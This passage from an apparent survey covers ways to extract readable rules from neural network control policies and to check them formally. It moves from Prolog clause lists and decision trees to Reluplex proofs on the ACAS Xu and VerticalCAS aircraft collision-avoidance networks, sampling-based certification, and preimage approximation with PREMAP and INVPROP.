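Garrido-Merchán extracts an ordered list of clauses in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The program uses the first clause whose condition is true. In one task, an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to query the network for its action in every one. An algorithm then adds clauses one at a time, preferring those that cover many states and match the network's action in most of them, and it needed six clauses for this task. For a network trained more briefly on the same task, a published program begins with these rules: go toward the goal if there is a path, otherwise pick up the key if standing on it, otherwise go toward the key.

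The order of the clauses in such a list matters. The sixth clause in that program has the agent pick something up whenever it isn't next to the door, which sounds absurd on its own, but the clause applies only in states that meet none of the first five conditions. To find where a late clause applies, one has to take the states that meet its condition and exclude those that meet any earlier one.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains a policy in sentences and turns them into testable rules. The system divides each feature into levels such as "low" and "high", choosing the thresholds with a small decision tree. For each action, it groups the logged states into clusters, discards the rarest combinations of levels, and reports the levels that all the remaining states in a cluster share.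 A template turns these levels into a sentence like "I do this action when interference is below medium and throughput is low". Each sentence then serves as a rule. If a state satisfies conditions for several actions, the system weighs the actions by how often the policy took each one under the matching condition. If a state satisfies none, the system uses the nearest condition.

Terra and colleagues compared this method with Hayes and Shah's from 2017, using two levels per feature. On Mountain Car and Cart Pole, the older method returned nothing, because every combination of levels occurred with at least one action, which left no condition to report. On Lunar Lander, it returned an average of 57 conditions, compared with 24 for the new method. Both methods matched the policy on less than half of the logged states there, so two levels are evidently too coarse for that task.

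The table lists the main results. Agreement is the share of states with the same action, except for ORCAID, where it is measured by mean squared error because the actions are continuous.

| Method and task | Regions or rules | Agreement with the policy | Return compared with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, Pong | 385 leaves | not reported | equal |
| ORCAID, Mountain Car | up to 8 before merging | error 0.017 | 98% |
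| ORCAID, half-cheetah | up to 64 before merging | error 0.051 | 78% |
| Voronoi, Mountain Car | 6 | not reported | 97% |
| Voronoi, Lunar Lander | 56 | not reported | 96% |
| Voronoi, BipedalWalker | 117 | not reported | 72% |
| Prolog, key and door | 6 clauses | 95% | about 110% |
| Prolog, larger key-and-door grid | 9 clauses | 91% | 98% |
| Text rules, antenna control, 2 levels | 17 conditions | 70% | 98% |
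| Text rules, antenna control, 6 levels | 20 conditions | 80% | 91% |

### Matching the return without matching the actions

In antenna control, a policy tilts the antennas of mobile-phone base stations. In the two rows for this task, the rules that agreed with the policy more often performed worse. Higher fidelity didn't always mean higher return for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, either. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that an ordinary tree had an action error of 0.056 and kept 17% of the return, while ORCAID had an error of 0.051 and kept 89%. RuleFit, an older method that adds up many small rules, had the largest error of the three, 0.077, but still kept 85%. Small deviations can build up over an episode until the robot falls, and an average error doesn't show whether they will.

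An identity that Garrido-Merchán uses explains why the two measures come apart. It gives the return that is lost when a rule set replaces the policy:

J(policy) − J(rules) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s) · A(s)

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. A(s) is how much better the policy's action in s is than the rule set's action, assuming the rules choose all later actions. When the two actions match, A(s) is zero.

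The product d(s) · A(s) can also be close to zero in a state where the rules and the policy choose different actions, either because the two actions are about equally good or because the policy rarely visits the state. A rule set can therefore match the policy's return and still misdescribe the policy's behavior in many rare states, such as a car's encounters with pedestrians wearing reflective strips.

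Agreement between the rules and the policy also guarantees little about return. The standard bound on the lost return is 2R·ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward in one step, ε is the share of the policy's visits on which the rules disagree with it, and γ is the discount factor. In the key-and-door task, γ is 0.99 and ε is 5%, so the bound is about 990. The rules' actual return was 0.07 higher than the policy's.

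The rules' better performance is a problem for anyone who wants them to describe the network. Training stopped once the networks succeeded in 95% of cases, but the six extracted clauses succeed every time. Someone who read only the clauses would conclude that the network always reaches the goal. Extraction removed the network's failures because a short list of general clauses can't represent them. Bastani and colleagues found the opposite in their simplified Pong, where the extracted tree missed the ball from certain starting positions near the edge of the screen but the original network did not. Extracted rules can therefore omit the policy's failures or introduce new ones. Proving that the network itself obeys a rule throughout the region the rule covers requires other methods.

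Leaving out rare states can raise the agreement score. When Terra and colleagues kept every combination of levels, their rules agreed with the policies on 63% of logged states, averaged over their tasks. Agreement rose to 67% when they kept only the most frequent combinations, up to 70% of each cluster, although about 4% of states then matched no condition.

A separate figure for each rule is more informative. Terra and colleagues weight each condition by the share of its logged states in which the policy took the action, which estimates the rule's purity. Such estimates are least reliable for rules that cover few states, since five agreements out of five don't establish a purity of 100%. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) studied this problem in rules extracted from classifiers made of many trees. Replacing raw frequencies with smoothed estimates during extraction reduced the median log-loss of the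 probabilities by 72% for one type of classifier, with no detectable change in how well the rules classified.

### Rules edited to perform better

Once the rules exist as a program, they can be edited to improve the return. Garrido-Merchán's system automatically adds, reorders or deletes clauses and keeps a change only if the return rises. He tried it on programs extracted from networks whose training he had cut short. These programs initially earned an average return of about 0.60. After at most two edits each, 14 of the 15 reached the best possible return of 0.812, and the other reached 0.811. Their agreement with the networks fell from 71% to 68%, which he accepts because he regards the result as a repaired program, not a faithful copy.

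After such an edit, the rule states what the policy should have done. In the first section's terms, it has moved from the revealed specification toward the ideal one, although its wording doesn't show this. Shortening rules carries a similar risk. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify extracted trees. They judge each cut by running the shortened tree and measuring its return, along with some proxies for readability. A branch that describes what the policy does in a rare situation contributes little to return, so this test gives little reason to keep it.

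Edited rules can still reveal something about a policy if one keeps them separate from the description of the policy. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirror an extracted rule, for example by exchanging left and right, and force the policy to follow it in the mirrored region. If the return rises, the policy must have been acting differently there, and worse. For a simulated swimmer with a symmetric body, this result suggested that the network hadn't fully learned the symmetry.

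### What makes a rule readable

Researchers mostly measure readability by size, since people can't keep hundreds of rules in mind. But a small model can be hard to read too. One of ORCAID's models for the swimmer divides the states into only two regions, and the test between them is

0.2·(angle 1) + 0.7·(angle 2) + 0.2·(speed 1) − 0.6·(speed 2) + 0.2·(rotation 1) > 0.4

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret the two sides as the power stroke and the recovery stroke. That is plausible, but the interpretation required an understanding of swimming robots and a picture of the posture. A linear controller is easy to read, but Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between their nearest-point regions may be too complex to give any insight.

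There is little direct evidence of how well people understand extracted rules. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left a human study for later and had six language models grade the rules instead. The grades favored ORCAID over ordinary trees on seven of nine tasks and were evenly split on the hopper and half-cheetah, the tasks with the two largest models. *ReShap* (2026) did study human participants, but its questions about the decision tree gave them values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615", so a person could follow the tree to the correct leaf without learning anything about the situation it describes.

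Well-chosen predicates can make a rule set much shorter. In a second key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán extracted rules on an 8×8 grid and tested them on other sizes. With a predicate for the next step on the shortest path to an object, nine clauses were typically enough, and they achieved almost the same return as the network on 6×6 and 16×16 grids. Decision trees that used cell coordinates needed about 360 to 390 leaves and achieved no return on the other sizes, because "column 5 or higher" refers to a different part of the room when the grid size changes.

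However, the predicate in the clause "go toward the key" uses a programmer-written search algorithm to find a path around walls and locked doors. The clause thus describes the network as taking the shortest path, whether or not it always does. On the original grid, the clauses agreed with the network on 91% of states, while trees that used relative positions agreed on about 99%.

Pixels make the problem harder because a single pixel has no useful name. A tree could test whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6, but nobody could use that rule. In Pong, VIPER imitated a network that received images, but the tree received the ball's position and velocity and a few measurements of the paddle's motion, which separate software had extracted from the images. This works in Pong because these few numbers contain nearly everything that matters. The tree's rules describe how the network's actions vary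 with those numbers, but not with anything else in the image that affects them. As with Hayes and Shah's predicates, a braking tree without a feature for reflective strips can't describe a failure caused by the strips, however much training data it gets.

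## Checking that a rule holds throughout its region

A rule read off a surrogate is a hypothesis about the network. For example, a leaf of an extracted tree might contain the rule "if the gap is under 3 metres and the closing speed is over 5 m/s, brake". The tree follows this rule by construction, but the network may not follow it in all of the infinitely many states in that region. Albarghouthi groups the methods for checking this into two families. Abstraction-based methods pass the whole region through the network at once and bound the outputs. Constraint-based methods search for an exception until they find one or prove that none exists.

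### Bounding the score over a region

The simplest bounds are intervals. The braking network from the earlier sections brakes when its score, ReLU(v − d) + ReLU(2 − d) − 1, is positive. Suppose the gap d is between 0 and 3 and the speed v is between 5 and 10.

- v − d is between 5 − 3 = 2 and 10 − 0 = 10, and the ReLU leaves these values unchanged.
- 2 − d is between −1 and 2, so its ReLU is between 0 and 2.
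- The score is therefore between 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and 10 + 2 − 1 = 11.

The lower bound is positive, so the network brakes everywhere in the region, and proving the rule took only a few additions. If the gap can be as large as 5, v − d can fall to 0 and the lower bound on the score is −1. This bound alone doesn't settle whether the rule holds, because the true score might never fall that low. But at d = 5 and v = 5 the network's score is exactly −1, so that state is an exception.

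The method can also give a negative lower bound when the rule holds. Suppose a retrained network subtracts a third term, ½ ReLU(v − 4), from the score. In the first region this term is between 0.5 and 3, so the interval lower bound becomes 2 + 0 − 3 − 1 = −2. This bound combines a speed of 5 in the first term with a speed of 10 in the third, and no state has both. The lowest actual score is 0.5, so the rule still holds.

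Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping each quantity as a formula in d and v for as long as possible. In this region v − d and v − 4 are always positive, so their ReLUs simply return their inputs. The input 2 − d can have either sign. For an input x between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) is never below the line 0 and never above the line ⅔(x + 1), which joins the two ends of its graph. Using the lower line gives

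score ≥ (v − d) + 0 − ½(v − 4) − 1 = ½v − d + 1

The speed now appears only once. The right-hand side is smallest at v = 5 and d = 3, where it is 0.5, which proves the rule. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs accumulate from layer to layer, so linear bounds can also become too loose.

The remedy is to split the region and bound each part separately. For the retrained network, halving the speed range lets plain intervals prove the rule from 7.5 to 10 m/s but not from 5 to 7.5 m/s. After two more splits at the lower end, intervals prove the rule on all four parts. When a rule is false, splitting helps locate the exceptions. If we cut the original network's larger region at a gap of 2.5 metres, then cut the far half at a speed of 7.5 m/s, intervals prove the rule on three-quarters of the region's area, so the exceptions must all be in the remaining quarter.

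Current verifiers combine linear bounds with such splits, as Marzari and colleagues describe. Some split the inputs, and others split on whether a neuron is on or off. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially. For policies that choose actions at random, Bacci and Parker use sampled states to decide where to split, targeting regions where the bounds on the action probabilities are too far apart. When a policy has several actions, a rule such as "the robot never drives forward here" depends on which action scores highest, so the verifier has to bound the differences between scores.

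### Searching for an exception with Reluplex

A constraint-based method writes the network, the region and the negation of the rule as one set of equations and inequalities, then searches for a solution, which would be an exception to the rule. Each ReLU has two cases, on and off. For the true braking rule, an exception would be a state with d ≤ 3, v ≥ 5 and a score of at most 0. The first ReLU is always on in this region, which leaves two cases. The score condition requires v ≤ 2d − 1 if the second ReLU is on and v ≤ d + 1 if it is off. Both limits are at most 4 here, but v is at least 5, so no exception exists.

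With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of them by adapting the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent temporarily and repairs them later. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest, because each split tightens the bounds on the others.

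They tested the solver on the neural version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes, compared with over 2 gigabytes for the lookup table they approximate. Their inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. Each network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

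According to one of the rules, a nearby intruder coming from the left leads the network to advise "strong right". Its exact region is:

- a distance of 250 to 400 feet
- a bearing of 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left, or about 11 to 23 degrees
- a heading within 0.005 radians of directly opposite
- a speed of 100 to 400 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 0 to 400 for the intruder

Reluplex proved this rule for one network in about five and a half hours. The English sentence is much broader than the proved region, which includes only almost exactly opposite headings. The rule also applies very late, because this network is for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation, when a horizontal distance under 500 feet counts as a near-collision.

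Other rules failed or remained open. One said that when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network either repeats it or reports no conflict. The solver found an exception after 11 hours, and Katz and colleagues planned to have the network retrained. Another rule said that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. This rule covered almost the whole input space, and the solver ran out of time. A third rule said that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory for a distant, much slower intruder. It failed in 35 of 36 networks, but these failures were acceptable because the networks are biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The written rule was too strict, but its failure still provided accurate information about how the networks behave.

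Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's proofs aren't guaranteed to be sound, because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It does include checks that keep the error small. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call these single-decision rules only sanity checks, because they don't show that the aircraft stay apart over time. That is a fair objection to using the rules as safety proofs, but a behavioral specification still needs rules of this kind.

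### Thousands of unsafe advisories

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) derives its rules from the physics of flight instead of intuition. It studies VerticalCAS (VCAS), a simplified open-source system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. VCAS advises pilots to climb, descend or do neither. Nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory, replace its lookup table.

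For each advisory, Julian and colleagues computed an unsafe region, the intruder positions for which a collision would become unavoidable even if the system issued its strongest correction one second later. An exception is a state in which the network gives an unsafe advisory although a safe one exists. The boundaries of these regions are parabolas, which Reluplex can't handle, so they replaced them with straight segments, drawn so that the unsafe region could only grow, and cut the result into small slices.

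This produced 42,032 checks, which took 11 hours on nine parallel threads. Reluplex found an exception in 3,957 of them, or about 9.4%. In roughly two-thirds of these, the advisory was "clear of conflict". Some exceptions are plainly serious, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and a collision is imminent.

The 9.4% is a share of slices that contain at least one exception, so it doesn't show how much of the state space is unsafe. Many exceptions lie where the unsafe regions for "climb" and "descend" meet at a single point. To avoid them, the network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, which Julian and colleagues concede is unrealistic to expect of an approximation. They also assumed the worst case for how long the aircraft might stay horizontally close, so some of the flagged advisories might be harmless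 in a real encounter. The straight segments don't seem to cause the exceptions, since a separate test found the same 1,476 whether the segments enlarged or shrank the unsafe region.

### Rules made from the network's own neurons

All these checks need someone to propose a rule first. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) instead takes the rule's region from the network, using the pattern of which neurons are on and off. As in the preimage worked out by hand, the network is linear wherever the whole pattern stays the same. In the braking network, the state d = 4, v = 8 turns the first neuron on and the second off. Every state with this pattern has v > d and d ≥ 2, and its score is v − d − 1. The car brakes when the score is positive, so it provably brakes whenever d ≥ 2 and v > d + 1. This rule, derived from a single state, covers more than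 half of the braking region.

Gopinath and colleagues call such a rule an *input property*. To widen it, their algorithm removes the constraints on the neurons one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, and uses Reluplex to check after each step whether the behavior still follows. At the first layer where it doesn't, the algorithm tries removing the constraints one neuron at a time.

In larger networks these regions are often tiny. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input properties for a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Half cover fewer than 20 images each, and two cover only one. *Layer properties* constrain neurons in a single hidden layer and leave earlier layers unconstrained, so each one combines many input regions. Six of the eight they list for this network cover between about 3,000 and 5,400 images. But a reader can't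 interpret "neurons 1 to 4, 7 and 9 of layer 7 have this pattern" without knowing what those neurons respond to.

The same trade-off appeared in an ACAS Xu network, for which Gopinath and colleagues had 384,221 labelled inputs. A pattern in the fifth layer that predicted "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of them. Reluplex could prove the prediction only after the researchers constrained more neurons, so the proved version may cover fewer inputs. They also translated part of the pattern back into input properties and proved 3,600 of these, which together covered only 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 each.

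To make the input properties readable, they fitted a box inside each region. One box says that the network reports no conflict when

- the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet
- the bearing is between 1.684 and 2.513 radians
- the heading is −2.83 radians
- the aircraft's own speed is between 414 and 507 feet per second, and the intruder's is 300

Experts on the system confirmed that boxes like this one described properties they hadn't known about. But this box allows only one heading and one intruder speed, so it has no volume in the five-dimensional input space, and a randomly chosen encounter would almost never fall inside it. Of the 20 other boxes in the paper's appendix, 18 also fix one or more inputs at a single value, as far as the printed precision shows.

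The patterns were more useful as intermediate steps in proofs, with one proof showing that a region leads to a pattern and another that the pattern leads to the behavior. Splitting the proof this way cut the time for one ACAS Xu rule from 31 minutes to 7. For a rule about distant intruders that had timed out after 12 hours, a more elaborate split into parallel jobs finished in a few hours. The proofs were limited to fully connected ReLU networks because Reluplex handled only those. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

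### Which features were enough for this decision

A user often wants to know which facts about a situation were sufficient for a particular decision. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives a rule that fixes some of the input's features and lets the others vary. The method only requires running the model. The algorithm in its forerunner, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that most improves agreement on sampled inputs, until agreement is high enough.

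*MAnchors* (2025) defines the guarantee over random variations of the original input that satisfy the rule. The share of these variations for which the model gives the original output is the rule's purity around that input, and it must be at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Of the rules that qualify, the method picks the one that applies to the most inputs.

An *abductive explanation* is a rule that holds always, rather than almost always, in the region it covers. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines it as a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. To find one, an algorithm frees each feature in turn and uses a solver to check whether the output could now change. If it could, the algorithm fixes the feature again. For the braking network at d = 0.5 and v = 8,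 the explanation is "d = 0.5", because the car brakes at any speed when the gap is under 1 metre. At d = 3 and v = 8, freeing either feature can stop the braking, so the explanation needs both values and covers only that state.

The result is minimal in that none of its features can be dropped, but a different explanation may use fewer. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that the shortest explanations can be far harder to find. An explanation must rule out every possible exception, so for each exception it must fix at least one feature on which the exception and the original input differ. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* develops this link between explanations and exceptions into a formal duality.

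Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to look for exceptions to Anchors' rules. They checked boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees and are much easier to check than neural networks. In a toy example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins implies reptile". A toad in the same dataset satisfies this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver repairs the rule to "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

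They then checked a rule for every distinct input in five datasets on income, loans, reoffending and credit. The last two columns give the average number of features in a rule.

| Dataset | Anchors' rules with an exception | Features in Anchors' rule | Features in proved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
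| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| German (credit) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures make Anchors look worse than it is, because a rule counts as failing if it has a single exception anywhere in the input space, including combinations of features that no real person has. An Anchors rule is only supposed to have high purity near one input, and a rule with one exception in a million could easily meet that standard. But the toad was a real entry in the dataset, so the exceptions are not all artificial. And a user who reads "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins implies reptile" can't tell which variations the rule was tested on.

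*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* uses an approximate counter to estimate how many exceptions each rule has. The counter estimates how many inputs satisfy a logical formula without listing them. *A Sea of Words* (2022) later gives a more favorable result for Anchors on a narrower question. It proves that for text models that are themselves simple if-then rules, an idealized version of Anchors gives meaningful explanations, although it can leave out words that occur too many times in the text.

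### Certifying a rule by sampling

When a network is too large for any solver, one can still test a rule on random states from its region. Suppose the rule's purity is below R. Each independent sample then agrees with the rule with probability less than R, so all n samples agree with probability less than Rⁿ. To keep this below a chosen error probability δ, one needs Rⁿ ≤ δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

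For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this gives 4.605 / 0.01005 = 458.2, so 459 samples without an exception certify a purity of at least 99% with 99% confidence. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. The false braking rule, with a purity of 98%, would pass this test only about once in 10,000 attempts. However, a rule with a purity of 99.5% would fail nine times out of ten, even though it meets the 99% requirement.

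Higher purity requires more samples, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − R). Certifying 99.9% purity takes 4,603 samples. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on the ACAS X systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If that many independent samples showed no exception, the share of exceptions would be at most about three in a million, again with 99% confidence. A solver's proof rules out exceptions entirely, which no finite number of samples can do.

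The confidence applies to one rule, chosen before the samples are drawn. VIPER's tree for Pong had 385 leaves, each giving one rule. Testing all of them with δ = 0.01 could let an average of up to about four insufficiently pure rules pass. Keeping the chance of any such error below 1% takes 1,051 samples per rule, or about 405,000 in all. The samples must also be new, because a rule will agree with the data that produced it.

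The certificate also holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Suppose a car fails to brake only for pedestrians in reflective clothing, who make up one in a thousand test encounters. The rule "the car brakes for pedestrians" then has a 63% chance of passing a test with 459 samples. The certificate of 99% purity would be correct for the test distribution, but the rule would fail every time the car met a road crew working at night in reflective clothing.

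## Computing every input that leads to a chosen action

The methods in the previous section start from a region, so someone first has to suspect where a policy might fail. An inverse query starts from a behavior, and its complete answer is the preimage, the set of all states in which the policy acts that way. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, such a set can help direct extra training to the states where a policy fails, help a controller avoid those states, and indicate how much risk remains.

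In practice, "all states" means all states within a bounded region that the user chooses, and that region can be narrow. In the usual test on VCAS, the simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the intruder's vertical speed is fixed, so only three of the four inputs vary.

### Exact enumeration

As noted earlier, the preimage of a flat-sided set of outputs under a ReLU network is a union of flat-sided pieces, at most one for each pattern of neurons that are on or off. For each neuron in the first layer, being on or off is a linear inequality on the input. Once these are fixed, the first layer's outputs are affine functions of the input, so the conditions on the second layer are also linear inequalities on the input, and so on through the network. The inputs with a given pattern therefore form a polyhedron, and on that polyhedron the network computes y = Ax + b for some matrix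 A and vector b. If the behavior is the set of outputs with Cy + e ≥ 0, substituting for y gives

C(Ax + b) + e ≥ 0

This is linear in x. Together with the pattern's own inequalities, it describes one piece of the preimage.

The braking network from the earlier sections has two neurons and so four patterns. It brakes when ReLU(v − d) + ReLU(2 − d) − 1 is positive, where the gap d and the speed v both lie between 0 and 10.

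| First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Where the car brakes | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | v − 2d + 1 | v > d, d < 2 and v > 2d − 1 | 17.5 |
| on | off | v − d − 1 | d ≥ 2 and v > d + 1 | 24.5 |
| off | on | 1 − d | v ≤ d and d < 1 | 0.5 |
| off | off | −1 | nowhere | 0 |

The areas add up to 42.5, the same total as before.

Matoba and Fleuret (2020) enumerated such pieces for the nine VCAS networks. Each network has one hidden layer of 21 neurons, which allows 2²¹ patterns, or about two million. At most 1,562 of them can occur, because each neuron switches at a plane in the three-dimensional input space, and 21 planes can cut that space into at most 1,562 parts. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) ran the exact method on these networks for the advisory "clear of conflict". The result had 131 polyhedra on average,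 and computing it took 6,363 seconds, about an hour and three-quarters. They report that the method could not handle controllers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

### PREMAP step by step

PREMAP, which developed from the 2023 paper, gives up exactness for speed. It returns a set of polytopes (bounded polyhedra) that don't overlap. To under-approximate a preimage, it works as follows:

1. Write the behavior as inequalities on the outputs. VCAS advises "clear of conflict" when that advisory scores at least as high as each of the other eight, which gives eight inequalities. Each one says that some function g(x) of the input is at least 0.
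2. Bound each g from below by a linear function of the input, as in the previous section.
3. Keep the inputs for which all the lower bounds are at least 0. Each bound contributes a half-space, and the half-spaces and the limits of the region together form a polytope. The true values of g are at least as high as the bounds, so every input in the polytope shows the behavior.
4. Sample the region to estimate how much of the preimage the polytope misses. The estimate is the region's volume times the difference between two shares: the samples that show the behavior and the samples inside the polytope.
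5. Cut the subregion with the largest missing volume in two, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on both parts until the coverage is high enough or time runs out.

A rule checker uses the linear bound to find the lowest score in a region. PREMAP keeps the bound as a function of the input and uses its sign to separate the states where the behavior is certain from the rest.

In the braking network, each neuron is on for some inputs in the full region and off for others. For such a neuron, ReLU(x) is at least αx for any slope α between 0 and 1, so PREMAP can use any slope in that range. With a slope of ½ for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the score is at least ½(v − d) − 1. This guarantees that the car brakes when v > d + 2, which covers 75% of the preimage. Raising the first slope to 1 guarantees braking when v > d + 1, which covers 95%.

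PREMAP searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on the polytope's estimated volume. The number of samples inside a polytope changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, so PREMAP replaces it with a smooth score that rises as each sample comes closer to satisfying all the inequalities.

The missing area here is 2 out of a total of 100. Of 10,000 random states, about 4,250 would be braking states and 4,050 would lie in the polygon, a difference of 200, or 2%.

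There are two ways to cut a region. An *input split* halves it along one input, and PREMAP tries each input to see which helps most. In this example, halving the gap range at 5 metres doesn't raise the coverage, but halving the speed range at 5 m/s raises it to 97%. The polygon is already exact in the faster half, so all the missing area is in the slower half, which PREMAP would cut next. A *neuron split* separates the states that turn a neuron on from those that turn it off. Splitting on the second neuron cuts the region at d = 2 and raises the coverage to 99.4%, because that neuron's contribution is now known exactly on both sides. Splitting on the first neuron as well gives the exact pieces in the table. Given enough time, neuron splits reach the exact preimage for any ReLU network.

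In larger networks with few inputs, input splits usually work better than neuron splits, because one cut can fix many neurons as active or inactive. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on Dubins rejoin, where a controller steers an aircraft into position near a lead aircraft. The network has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons. On a small region, two polytopes from input splits covered 94.5% of the preimage, while 226 from neuron splits covered 75%. For images, PREMAP uses neuron splits, since trying a cut along each of hundreds of pixels takes too much memory.

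In the 2023 VCAS experiment, an average of 12 polytopes, compared with 131 polyhedra in the exact answer, covered 91.0% of the preimage and took 11.3 seconds to compute.

The polytopes are guaranteed to be correct whichever samples are drawn, but the coverage is only an estimate. An estimate can't prove a claim such as "the network advises 'clear of conflict' in at least 90% of this region", so the 2023 version calculates the exact volume of the polytopes before reporting the claim as proved. In a later test, Zhang and colleagues used a VCAS scenario in which "clear of conflict" is the correct advice, and PREMAP's polytopes filled 90.8% of the region after 5.6 seconds. In the other 9.2%, the network may give wrong advice, or it may give correct advice that the polytopes miss.

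### Bounding the preimage from outside

Replacing the lower bounds with upper bounds gives an over-approximation, a region outside which the behavior never occurs. For the braking network, the upper bounds give the condition ½v − 0.7d + 6 > 0, which excludes only one corner with an area of 1.4. The car brakes in only 43% of the remaining region, so the over-approximation is almost useless without splitting from the start.

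INVPROP (Kotha et al., 2023) computes over-approximations. It uses the behavior to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. For example, if the car brakes at a gap of more than 2 metres, the first neuron's output must be above 1, because the second neuron contributes nothing there. The method can ignore inputs that break this condition, because they can't belong to the preimage.

On a parking task with two inputs, INVPROP's over-approximations averaged 1.059 times the volume of the preimage and took 0.84 seconds, while PREMAP's averaged 1.081 times the volume and took 1.15 seconds. But INVPROP refines the bounds of every layer, which takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth. On Dubins rejoin, a newer version of INVPROP reached a ratio of 1.876 after 361 seconds, while PREMAP reached 1.232 in under 9 seconds. On Cartpole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart,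 INVPROP reached a tighter ratio than PREMAP, 1.119 against 1.242, but took 225 seconds instead of 6. Zhang and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and had set PREMAP to stop at 1.25. They attribute PREMAP's advantage mainly to how it chooses where to split.

The reciprocal of this ratio is the purity, so a ratio of 1.25 means that the behavior occurs in 80% of the returned set.

### What PREMAP2 adds

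*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which keeps the same procedure but makes each split more effective. The original method splits on the neuron that divides the samples most evenly, while PREMAP2 selects a neuron mainly by how much error its linear bounds introduce. PREMAP2 also uses each split to tighten the bounds on earlier layers and on the inputs. It draws new samples when a subregion has too few, and it skips the computationally intensive optimization for subregions where no sample shows the behavior.

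Björklund and colleagues compared the two versions on a CPU using only neuron splits, with a limit of ten minutes and ten runs per task. The table gives the average coverage of the under-approximations.

| Task | Target | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 0.90 | 0.905 in 3.9 s | 0.964 in 0.8 s |
| Cartpole | 0.75 | 0.266 at the limit | 0.776 in 21 s |
| Lunar Lander | 0.75 | 0.488 at the limit | 0.750 in 30 s |
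| Dubins rejoin | 0.75 | 0.000 at the limit | 0.465 at the limit |

PREMAP2 computed the over-approximation for Dubins rejoin in only about 2 seconds, with a ratio of 1.238. Over-approximations are often easier because the limits of each subregion enclose the part of the preimage inside it, whereas an under-approximation has to fit inside every boundary of the preimage.

Zhang and colleagues had reached a better result than 0.465 on the same task in a separate experiment with input splits. They got 0.751 in 183 seconds with the original PREMAP, using the same range for the input they varied. The table therefore measures progress in neuron splitting, which matters mainly for policies with many inputs.

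Using both kinds of approximation sorts inputs into three groups. Björklund and colleagues did this for a small network with two inputs that flags outliers. The network flags every input outside the over-approximation of "not flagged" and no input inside the under-approximation. The approximations don't settle whether it flags the inputs between them. Computing the over-approximation took 2.9 seconds, and computing the under-approximation took 6.9 seconds.

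### Patches on images

Preimage methods can handle images if most pixels stay fixed. In a *patch* problem, the pixels in a small rectangle of one photograph can take any values, and the region is the set of all the resulting images. The preimage is the set of patches that leave the classification correct.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a six-layer network that reads handwritten digits. For a 3×3 patch in the center of the image, a single polytope covered the whole preimage, according to a sampling estimate. For a central 4×4 patch, PREMAP covered only 43% of the preimage after more than eight minutes. For a 7×7 patch in the corner, it covered 86% after six seconds. The central pixels have more influence on the output, so more neurons can switch on or off as the patch varies.

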